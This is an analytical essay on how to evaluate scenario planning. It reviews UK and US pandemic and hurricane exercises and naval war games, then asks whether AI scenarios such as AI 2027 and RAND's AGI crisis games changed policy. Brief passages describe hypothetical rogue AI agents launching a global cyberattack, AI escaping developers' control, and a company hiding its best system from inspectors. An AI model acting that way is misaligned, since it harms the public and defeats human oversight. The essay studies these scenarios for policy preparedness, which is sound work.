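Medical researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades. Patients differ, many recover without treatment, and doctors don't choose treatments at random. Shardul Phadnis, who led the experiments with transport experts, draws on medical research in *Evaluating effects of scenario planning* to propose 13 ways of evaluating the practice.

The most convincing would be a randomised trial. To compare the formats, it could work like this:

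1. Recruit several hundred companies and group them by industry, size and recent profits.
2. Within each group, randomly assign companies to a single storyline, a matrix, or ordinary planning.
3. Give all three the same facts, the same number of workshop hours and equally good facilitators. Otherwise, a company might benefit simply because its managers spent four days talking to each other.
4. Choose the measures of success in advance. These could include how soon a company acts after a shock, how much money it loses and whether it survives.
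5. Follow every company for several years, including those that abandon the exercise. If the researchers dropped those companies, the scenario groups would end up with a larger share of well-organised ones.
6. Have people who don't know which company received which format assess the results.

The main obstacle to testing this is the number of companies required. Suppose half of the companies with ordinary planning get through a shock without serious losses, and using a scenario matrix raises that share to 65 percent. Researchers would need about 170 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

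Detecting a difference between the two formats would be much harder, because they probably differ less from each other than from ordinary planning. If 60 percent of the companies with a storyline got through a serious shock, compared with 65 percent of those with a matrix, the researchers would need nearly 1,500 companies in each group. If only one company in three met such a shock during the study, they would need three times as many.

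A large multinational could run a smaller trial among its own subsidiaries. Head office could randomly give each one either a storyline or a matrix, then stage the same surprise for all of them six months later, such as the loss of a main supplier. Researchers could measure how long each subsidiary took to find another supplier and whether its managers had the authority to sign a contract. This would test what the subsidiaries could do as well as what their managers believed. It would not show how they would cope with a real crisis, when competitors would be trying to hire the same supplier.

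Researchers could also start with a past shock, find companies that failed and similar ones that survived, and have people who don't know the outcomes examine planning documents written before the shock. This would be much cheaper than a trial and would not require waiting for another shock. It could not rule out reverse causation, but it would not rely on managers' memories, which caused much of the disagreement about Shell.

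Planners could make this question easier to answer by registering each exercise before anyone knows how it turns out, as medical researchers do with drug trials. A public register would record which companies used which format and what they hoped to achieve. Researchers could then count the exercises that led to nothing or to a bad investment, as well as those that people later wrote articles about.

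## Have scenarios and exercises prepared governments for shocks?

After a national disaster, a government often has to show what it had planned, whereas a company can keep a failed exercise private. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could legally compel documents and sworn testimony. In *Module 1 report*, the inquiry's chair, Hallett (2024), drew on more than 18,000 documents and 68 witnesses and concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

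### Britain's missing scenario

Before Covid-19, the British government described each major risk through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which was supposed to be challenging but plausible. Its two scenarios for infectious disease were an influenza pandemic and a new disease modelled on SARS, a coronavirus disease that reached many countries in 2002 and 2003 but never became a pandemic.

| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic | New disease other than influenza |
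|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths | 200 deaths |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths | 101 to 1,000 deaths |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths | 200 deaths |

By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed about 226,000 people in Britain, over 1,100 times the 2019 figure for a new disease and a little over a quarter of the figure for influenza. But the influenza figure was for a virus spreading almost unchecked, while the Covid-19 deaths occurred despite lockdowns and vaccines.

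Britain therefore had more than one scenario, but they left a gap, which is easy to see in a matrix:

| | Small outbreak | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Routine work for the health service | The main planning scenario |
| Another disease | The SARS-like scenario | No scenario, and the cell where Covid-19 belonged |

The gap mattered because health officials had planned a different response to each scenario. For small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, they planned to test patients, trace their contacts and isolate them. For a pandemic, they planned to treat the sick and manage the deaths. Nobody had worked out how to test and trace on a national scale. Hallett found no good explanation for why the two sets of plans were so separate.

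The plan for a pandemic was a 2011 influenza strategy. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and 2.5 percent of those people would die. With 67 million people, that comes to:

67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The strategy assumed that Britain almost certainly couldn't keep out or contain a new virus. It asked healthy people to carry on as normal as far as possible and to follow advice voluntarily. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that assuming the virus couldn't be stopped did more damage than the decision to plan for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, but he had been in charge of it for 18 months. His predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, said he "half" agreed.

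If Hancock is right, the scenarios needed to vary the government's response as well as the virus. Officials could have added a coronavirus scenario and still assumed in every scenario that the virus would spread unchecked.

### Was one scenario a reasonable choice?

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach. She told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, and that her unit lacked the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. The system was supposed to build up resources, such as hospital capacity, for one demanding scenario and then adapt them to whatever happened. Experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest danger of this kind, and it still is. George Osborne, a former finance minister, said that as far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had planned for a population staying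 at home for months.

Hallett accepts that influenza deserved priority but does not accept that Covid-19 was unforeseeable. Two other deadly coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused serious outbreaks, and one of the inquiry's experts called a coronavirus pandemic "a reasonable bet" before 2020. A review of the 2009 influenza pandemic had also warned the government that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.

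The 2011 strategy said that plans should suit many scenarios and could work for a disease like SARS. Adapting resources in this way was sensible in principle, but officials never tested the claim with a different disease at pandemic scale, and they didn't update the strategy in the eight years before Covid-19. When the pandemic came, the government abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown, with no guidelines for when to start one or what it should achieve.

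### What two exercises found

Exercise Cygnus took place from 18 to 20 October 2016, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020). More than 950 people took part, including officials from 13 government departments, and they held four mock meetings of the government's crisis committee. The exercise began in the seventh week of a fictional influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Because it started that late, the players could not practise stopping the virus early.

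A report on the Cygnus exercise, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), found that Britain's command structures were sound but its plans and resources were inadequate for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, for example, planned to make room by moving patients into social care, which would have needed much more support to take them.

In February 2017, ministers agreed to study several kinds of pandemic, more radical ways to slow transmission, and whether non-essential workers should stay at home. They set up a board to improve preparedness, but its work plan left out all three subjects. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials were busy preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By January 2020 its programme was two years behind schedule. The board had drafted emergency legislation and done some work on managing deaths, but plans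 for extra hospital and care capacity were incomplete.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* later gave a more favourable account, stating that the government accepted and acted on all 22 recommendations. Both accounts can be true, because the government could have acted on a recommendation without finishing the work. An official analysis, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), acknowledges that the board's work didn't match the 22 lessons one for one.

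A much smaller exercise more closely resembled Covid-19. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak in England that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak. They listed 12 actions, including a plan to increase testing, a report on the South Korean response, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

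The health department was supposed to assign the actions to people but never did. It partly completed some of them, but not the report on South Korea or the work on quarantine. In September 2020 it admitted that learning more from Asian countries might have led it to build testing systems sooner.

Alice and Cygnus took place in the same year, and combining them would have given officials a scenario for a coronavirus pandemic. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency asked how Britain might slow a new disease that spread on such a scale. Secrecy made it less likely that anyone would ask. Local councils would have had to help with quarantine, but their national association didn't learn of Alice until autumn 2022. Only 8 of the 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus.

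This is the closest public test of one scenario against several, and it gives qualified support for using several. The second scenario covered the right questions four years before Covid-19, but it changed little because nobody was responsible for answering them. South Korea did build testing laboratories and isolation rooms after MERS, but it had suffered a real outbreak, which may persuade a government more than any exercise.

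Nobody can say how many lives better planning would have saved. Hallett thinks Britain could have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost. But according to NEN's *COVID verdict*, her second report found that the UK's four governments often did "too little, too late" once the pandemic began, so they could have made the same mistakes even with better plans.

### What Britain changed

Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single worst cases and consider a wider range of scenarios for each risk. The UK Government (2025) agreed that it shouldn't plan from one scenario in isolation. Its guidance now requires departments to write several, and the national risk assessment lists scenarios separately if they would need very different responses. But the government still considers a single reasonable worst case the right benchmark for building resources that could help in any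 emergency. Departments could therefore write several scenarios but spend money on only one.

It also started to organise its response plans by how a disease spreads: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by contact, or through carriers such as insects. This helps because officials can prepare for a route of transmission without guessing which disease will emerge. The first plan covers airborne diseases, including influenza and Covid-19.

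The government rejected other recommendations, including a single British strategy for all major emergencies, which it thought would be unwieldy. It also avoided creating an independent body to oversee preparedness (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). In an April 2025 letter to Hallett, McFadden, the minister responsible, promised that a separate review would consider how to bring in more independent scrutiny (McFadden, 2025, *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett*).

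In autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, which NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* calls the first exercise of its kind in nearly a decade. Thousands of people responded to a simulated outbreak that began on a fictional island. It involved a new enterovirus, from a family of viruses that usually cause mild illness. The exercise had three main days, covering the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage, according to a ministerial statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2025). Pegasus avoided two limitations of Cygnus by starting at the beginning of the outbreak and using a virus other than influenza.

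The exercise still used only one disease. *Pandemic Preparedness* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2025) says the lessons will apply to many others. Officials said much the same about influenza before 2020, so the claim needs testing with a disease that spreads differently.

In March 2026 a new UK strategy replaced the one from 2011. The minister who announced it cited about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK Government describes the strategy as a way to prepare for different scenarios, not a plan for responding to a pandemic. Hallett wanted governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise. The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise's third day, although the government added a final phase on recovery, planned for summer 2026.

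### Two American rehearsals

In July 2004, the American emergency agency FEMA brought about 300 officials together in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary hurricane called Pam. Pam had winds of 120 miles an hour and sent a surge of water over the levees that protect New Orleans from flooding. In the scenario, more than a million people fled and over 60,000 died. The officials worked in groups to write plans for tasks such as rescue, shelter and medical care.

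Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1,400 to 1,800. The flood resembled the one in the exercise, but much of the water came through broken levees, whereas in Pam it had flowed over the top. As in the British influenza strategy, planners in the exercise took the disaster as given and worked on how to respond.

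Pam did improve the response in some ways. Participants drafted a plan for boats to take people to high ground, and rescuers did this during Katrina. But the plan for moving those people onward was unfinished, and many waited for days in the heat. Officials also knew that roughly 100,000 residents had no car. A Senate committee's 2006 investigation, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, found that the state transport department was responsible for arranging their evacuation but had done almost nothing. FEMA had postponed follow-up sessions to Pam for lack of money.

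Governments had even less time to act on Crimson Contagion, an exercise that the American health department ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China to the United States, where it infected 110 million people and killed 586,000. Twelve states and many federal agencies took part.

The exercise showed that the health department lacked the money and clear legal authority to lead the response. Agencies disagreed about who was in charge, states didn't know how to request equipment, and American factories couldn't make enough masks and other supplies. The *New York Times* published a draft of the findings in March 2020. By then the same problems had appeared in the response to Covid-19, and that month the White House put FEMA in charge in place of the health department. American deaths from Covid-19 passed the exercise's total in 2021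 and eventually exceeded 1.1 million.

The first American case came only five months after the exercise ended. No government could have rebuilt its medical supply industry in that time, but it could have settled who was in charge. It makes sense to separate the lessons a government can act on quickly from those it can't, because a decision about authority costs little and can take effect within weeks.

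Both exercises were fairly accurate, but governments mostly failed to act on them. They also show that resemblance to the later event is of little use in itself. Pam's projected death toll was at least 30 times too high, but that error would not have made a finished plan for buses any less useful.

### Did games win the Pacific war?

The most famous success comes from the Naval War College, which trains senior American naval officers. In the 1920s and 1930s, students there repeatedly played out a war with Japan, moving model ships across a floor while umpires worked out the results. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who studied at the college and later commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, said there in 1960 that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the Japanese kamikaze suicide attacks.

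Historians agree that the games mattered. Michael Vlahos counted 136 strategic games at the college between the wars, 127 of them against Japan. Norman Friedman argues in *Winning a Future War* that the games taught the navy how to use aircraft carriers. They showed that the side that launched many aircraft first had a great advantage. Joseph Reeves, who had studied and taught at the college, then took command of the fleet's aircraft and greatly increased the number that its first carrier could operate.

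The games also showed that a fleet that rushed across the Pacific to save the Philippines would arrive damaged and far from any repair yard. This helped persuade the navy to advance more slowly and capture bases on the way. The games were only part of the reason, because planners in Washington studied the same problem and the navy tested its ideas in large exercises at sea.

Nimitz exaggerated, perhaps out of politeness to his hosts. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the navy, as did Japan's skill at fighting at night and the range of its torpedoes. In August 1942, off Savo Island, the Allies lost four cruisers in one night to a Japanese force that suffered little damage. The games had also used submarines mostly to support the battle fleet, but in the war submarines did enormous damage to Japanese merchant shipping.

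The naval games had several advantages over Cygnus. The navy repeated them for two decades, with different moves and results, so the players explored many branches of one conflict. Many players later commanded ships and fleets, where they needed what they had learned. The navy could also test an idea at sea and then build ships to suit it. But the college had fixed one critical uncertainty, the enemy, and happened to get it right. If the games had been against Britain, the navy would probably have learned less about capturing Pacific islands.

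### Planning for predictions to fail

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, argues that predictions about future wars fail so regularly that defence planners should treat failure as normal. He accepts that planners must still make predictions, because they have to design ships and aircraft that will be in use for decades, but he wants them to prepare for those predictions to be wrong as well.

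His recommendations aim to make mistakes easier to correct. Armed forces should shorten the time between designing equipment and using it, so that they don't have to predict so far ahead. They should prefer equipment they can adapt to new tasks, and factories that can quickly change what they make. They should buy some equipment to last a shorter time instead of committing to it for 40 years, and keep several competing approaches going in case the favourite fails.

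Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, gave the Covid-19 Inquiry similar advice. They wanted general capabilities that people could combine in different ways, such as laboratories that can quickly expand testing for any disease.

But governments can easily overestimate how flexible their plans are. British officials believed that their influenza plans were flexible, but the country's testing system could handle only small numbers of cases of a new disease. Danzig's approach therefore still needs scenarios to test how much a supposedly flexible system can handle. A health department could give its laboratories an unfamiliar virus and a hundred times the usual number of samples, then see how long they take to catch up.

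### Which cases get remembered?

| Case | Format | What it depicted | What changed beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British influenza planning and Cygnus | One worst case, tested in a three-day exercise | An influenza pandemic that nobody could stop | Draft legislation and some plans for managing deaths | A coronavirus pandemic; the government abandoned its strategy |
| Alice | One small exercise | 50 cases of MERS | Some actions partly completed | Britain had to build mass testing and tracing from scratch |
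| Pam | Planning workshops around one storyline | A hurricane that floods New Orleans | A draft rescue plan, but little transport | A similar flood with far fewer deaths |
| Crimson Contagion | A series of exercises around one storyline | An influenza pandemic that starts in China | Very little in five months | A coronavirus pandemic with similar confusion |
| Naval War College | Many games with different moves | War with Japan | Carrier tactics and the plan for crossing the Pacific | The United States won, after several surprises |

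Like the company success stories, these cases are a biased sample. Pam and Crimson Contagion are famous because similar disasters followed soon after, and Nimitz's remark is famous because his side won. Hardly anyone writes about exercises for disasters that never came, so nobody knows how often they led to useful reforms or wasted money.

Public inquiries add a different bias, because they usually follow disasters. Suppose 100 exercises each reveal a serious weakness, and governments fix 60 of them and ignore 40. Real shocks later test 20 of these weaknesses, 12 fixed and 8 ignored. If a quarter of the fixed ones and three-quarters of the ignored ones lead to disaster, three disasters will follow fixes and six will follow ignored warnings. Inquiries into all nine would find that governments had ignored the warning in 67 percent of cases, although they had ignored only 40 percent of all warnings.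 The 11 shocks that didn't become disasters might never get an inquiry, even though they include the nine shocks in which a fix worked.

Hallett recommended that British governments publish an action plan within six months of every exercise and keep all the reports and plans in one online archive. She meant this to stop officials forgetting what they had learned, but researchers could also use the archive as they would a register of company exercises.

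## What have AI scenarios led organisations to do?

Senior politicians and officials have read AI scenarios, and some have used them to test policies or rehearse a crisis. But there seems to be no public evidence that any of these scenarios changed a particular decision by a government or company.

A scenario can have some influence without changing a decision. Suppose the imaginary ministry's minister reads *AI 2027* and brings it up at a meeting. Her officials test their inspection plan against the scenario and find that the plan fails if a company hides its best system. The ministry then adds legal protection for whistleblowers. Only this last step changes a decision, and the process could have stopped at any point before it.

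| Scenarios | Audience | Furthest stage with public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Millions of readers, including the American vice president | Discussed |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Podcast listeners and people who follow AI policy | Discussed |
| British AI 2030 scenarios | Government departments | Used to test policies, according to the office that wrote them |
| Canadian national security scenarios | About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives | Discussed, leading to recommendations |
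| RAND's crisis exercises | Officials, researchers, technologists and industry leaders | Used to practise decisions |

### A vice president reads *AI 2027*

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is JD Vance, the American vice president. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published an interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Six days later he published one with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), in which Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance didn't name the paper, but Kokotajlo was the guest Douthat had just mentioned.

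Vance did not seem to expect AI to change the world as fast as it does in the story. He expected AI to make truck drivers safer and better paid instead of putting millions of them out of work, and agreed when Douthat said this implied fairly slow change. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots and about the collapse of cybersecurity.

Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and end up dominating the United States through AI. He didn't dismiss a pause, but he gave the usual argument against one. His answer doesn't show how much the story influenced him. In a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, two months before the story came out, he had already played down worries about AI safety and stressed American leadership. Douthat had also mentioned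 an arms race in the question, so Vance might have answered the same way without reading the story.

American policy did not visibly move towards a slowdown afterwards. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan with 103 recommendations. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* quotes the plan's claim that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In May 2026 Vance was still talking about winning the race and balancing that with safety, according to The Dialog's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). The story might still have made him more cautious than he would otherwise have been, but there is no public evidence of this.

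*AI 2027* has had a clearer influence on people who write about AI policy. Kokotajlo commented on the 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, which cites the story. He has discussed the story with Lawfare's legal and policy audience, telling people who expect to muddle through that it might show what muddling through looks like. The team's round-up of reactions includes an argument with a YouTube commentator who thought the forecast ignored some differences between AI's test scores and its usefulness in real work. These are signs of a lively debate, which can eventually affect policy, but they don't show that it has.

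### Has Plan A affected legislation?

On 3 September 2026, about two months after Plan A came out, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. His bill would tell the American government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders had also interviewed Kokotajlo, but neither the interview nor the timing establishes that Plan A led to the proposal.

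The details don't support this. Plan A delays superintelligence instead of banning it forever, so Sanders's proposal is closer to Plan S, the shutdown that Plan A describes as too hard to agree on. Sanders said he was acting because AI companies' leaders were admitting they were losing control of their technology. OpenAI also released a powerful new model that day. Sanders had enough reasons to act without Plan A, although the plan may have made international limits seem more practical.

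Unusual proposals are easier to trace to a source than general concern about AI. Rodriguez and Cox list several smaller measures that Kokotajlo supports, such as requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research and development. If a bill contained the same split and its drafters had met the Plan A team, it would be much better evidence of influence than a speech about the dangers of superintelligence. The evidence would be stronger still if an earlier draft of the bill lacked the rule.

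The influence of *AI 2027* on organisations is harder to trace because it recommends neither of its endings. However, the hopeful ending begins when the government brings in more outside oversight, and readers could reasonably take that as advice, even if it was not intended that way.

### What governments did with their own scenarios

The evidence of practical use is stronger for the British scenarios. Their 2026 foreword says that departments have used the first set to test policies, and the Government Office for Science adds that the scenarios are "in regular demand". But the foreword and introduction don't name a policy that a department changed as a result. The Office also has an interest in showing that its work is useful.

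The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute helped with the 2026 revision, so some of the officials who deal most closely with AI worked on the scenarios themselves. That may affect their judgement more than reading the finished report would, but their involvement doesn't show that they changed a policy.

The Office now wants the whole government to use the set as a shared baseline, with each department adding details for its own work. This could stop the health and interior ministries from making plans that assume incompatible futures. It could also spread the set's gaps to every department. Because the set has only one takeoff before 2030, they might all neglect a takeoff that goes differently.

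In Canada, the research centre CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop on 26 March 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios* describes five futures for 2030, based on how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. The workshop's organisers suggested a different response to each:

- If AI stalls, promote its use and strengthen cyber defences.
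- If AI becomes much more capable but stays below human level, manage the disruption and coordinate regulation.
- If several countries or companies have superintelligence they can control, cooperate to reduce the risk of war.
- If only one has it, cooperate to make sure it serves everyone.
- If nobody could control superintelligence, cooperate to prevent anyone from building it.

The workshop, which Canada co-hosted, included security and intelligence officials who could use its ideas. Participants' recommendations included arms-control agreements on AI and a ban on building human-level AI until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. But the final report does not represent the views of every participant, and it presents its findings as preliminary. Canada's role as co-host does not mean that its government adopted these policies.

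The Canadian government held the workshop eight days before *AI 2027* came out, so that story can't have inspired it. The workshop's report, published in 2026, lists *AI 2027* and CFG's scenarios as examples of similar work, so someone who saw only the report might think the story had prompted the workshop.

Comparing these cases could lead readers to underestimate how useful single stories are or how influential scenario sets are. Vance talked about his reading on a popular podcast, whereas officials usually advise ministers in private. A department might have tested a bad policy in five scenarios and dropped it without anyone outside government hearing about it. The lack of public evidence is therefore a weak reason to think that the British and Canadian scenarios changed nothing.

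### Practising for an AI crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is roughly as capable as people at most tasks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario is both an emergency and a signpost on a path to a future transformed by AI. Players act out a meeting of the president's top security advisers, led by someone playing the national security adviser. They discuss what the emergency means and what the government could do, then recommend a response.

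Smith and colleagues report on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. Players have to respond to the attack and decide what it implies about AI systems that haven't yet caused any trouble. A government could restore its power stations within a week and still not know whether to let companies keep training more capable agents.

The "Viral Uplift" scenario begins with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, which causes a pandemic. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report running it ten times with a total of 119 people, including senior government officials. Each game had about 12 people, roughly the size of a real meeting of this kind.

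The wider programme also used small groups. According to RAND's Girven, the RAND team ran 52 two-hour games based on nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is around 13 players per game (1,400 ÷ 52 ÷ 2). Britain's Exercise Cygnus involved 950 people over three days. If all of them had taken part for eight hours each day, that one exercise would have used 22,800 hours, about 16 times as many as the RAND games.

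Short games are easy to repeat with different players, so organisers can see whether a problem comes up every time or only when one person misunderstands the situation. A series of short games can also cover several kinds of crisis, whereas Cygnus covered only influenza. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has now run hundreds of these simulations. Players can discover in two hours that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, but settling who should have it could take months.

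In another game, players act as competing governments and AI developers. In 43 games over four years, its facilitators saw that races made the simulated world less stable, that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with national ones, and that cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. These lessons are plausible, but they partly depend on the designers' rules, since players who race will usually get into trouble if the rules make racing dangerous.

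Girven says RAND's games are meant for preparedness rather than prediction. By that standard, what officials do afterwards matters more than the number of games. RAND can recommend a new emergency power, but only Congress or the government can create one. Even the British health department failed to follow up its own Exercise Alice, and an outside organisation has less power to make officials do so.

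### How a forecast changes what it predicts

A forecast is reflexive if people's reactions to it affect whether it comes true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The American chip industry then used it as a baseline for its plans. Companies invested to keep up because they expected their rivals to do the same. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

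A warning can have the opposite effect. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 50 percent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast lead people to take precautions that reduce the chance by 4 points. Publishing "50 percent" would then reduce the chance to 30 percent (50 − 0.4 × 50), so the forecast would be too high because people acted on it.

The forecaster could allow for this reaction and publish 36 percent, which would be about right (50 − 0.4 × 36 ≈ 36). But the accident would be more likely than if the forecaster had published the less accurate 50 percent. Publishing 90 percent would reduce the chance to 14 percent, which gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, though exaggerating would probably work only until people noticed.

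A more honest solution is to give two forecasts, a 50 percent chance without new precautions and a 30 percent chance with them. Only one of the two can be checked later, because the government will either take the precautions or not. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a single probability doesn't show what their choices would change. They recommend combining these conditional forecasts with scenario planning, but warn that this rarely happens unless senior people insist on it.

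### Do stories about a race encourage one?

In *AI 2027*, a Chinese company is only two months behind its American rival when officials have to decide whether to slow down. Critics worry that stories like this make real governments more likely to race. The story's defenders reply that people won't try to stop a race until they see where it could lead.

Both effects are possible. Suppose the American government scores four outcomes from 0 to 10:

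| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows down | 8 | 0 |
| America races | 6 | 3 |

America does best if both countries slow down, but slowing down alone is disastrous. If American officials think there is a 70 percent chance that China will slow down, the expected score is 5.6 for slowing down and 5.1 for racing. If a story lowers their estimate to 50 percent, the scores become 4 and 4.5, so they would switch to racing even though nothing about China has changed.

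But the same story may also convince them that the winner of a race would probably lose control of its AI. Suppose this lowers both scores for racing by 2 points. At a 50 percent chance that China slows down, racing now scores only 2.5, so slowing down is better again. The effect of *AI 2027* on readers therefore depends on whether they remember the close Chinese rival or the AI that neither country could control. When Vance was asked about a pause, he talked about China.

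If officials thought winning alone was better than both countries slowing down, the effect of *AI 2027* on their trust in China would hardly matter. Changing the 6 in the original table to a 9 makes racing the better choice whatever China does. American officials were worried about competition with China long before the story came out, so it can't be the main cause of the race and at most reinforced an existing belief.

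Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match the rules. He argues that China's progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. If so, slowing down alone should score much higher than 0. With a score of 4, it would be the better choice even if China were certain to race. But Chinese developers are only months behind and might keep advancing on their own.

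Others think the race is partly a misunderstanding. At an event organised by Sanders, the Chinese scholar Xue Lan called it an "inaccurate narrative" and said the two countries share an interest in AI safety research, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. American officials have little reason to take this on trust. Plan A would let each country check what the other was doing. It argues that this is feasible because about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, and estimates that the first inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion.
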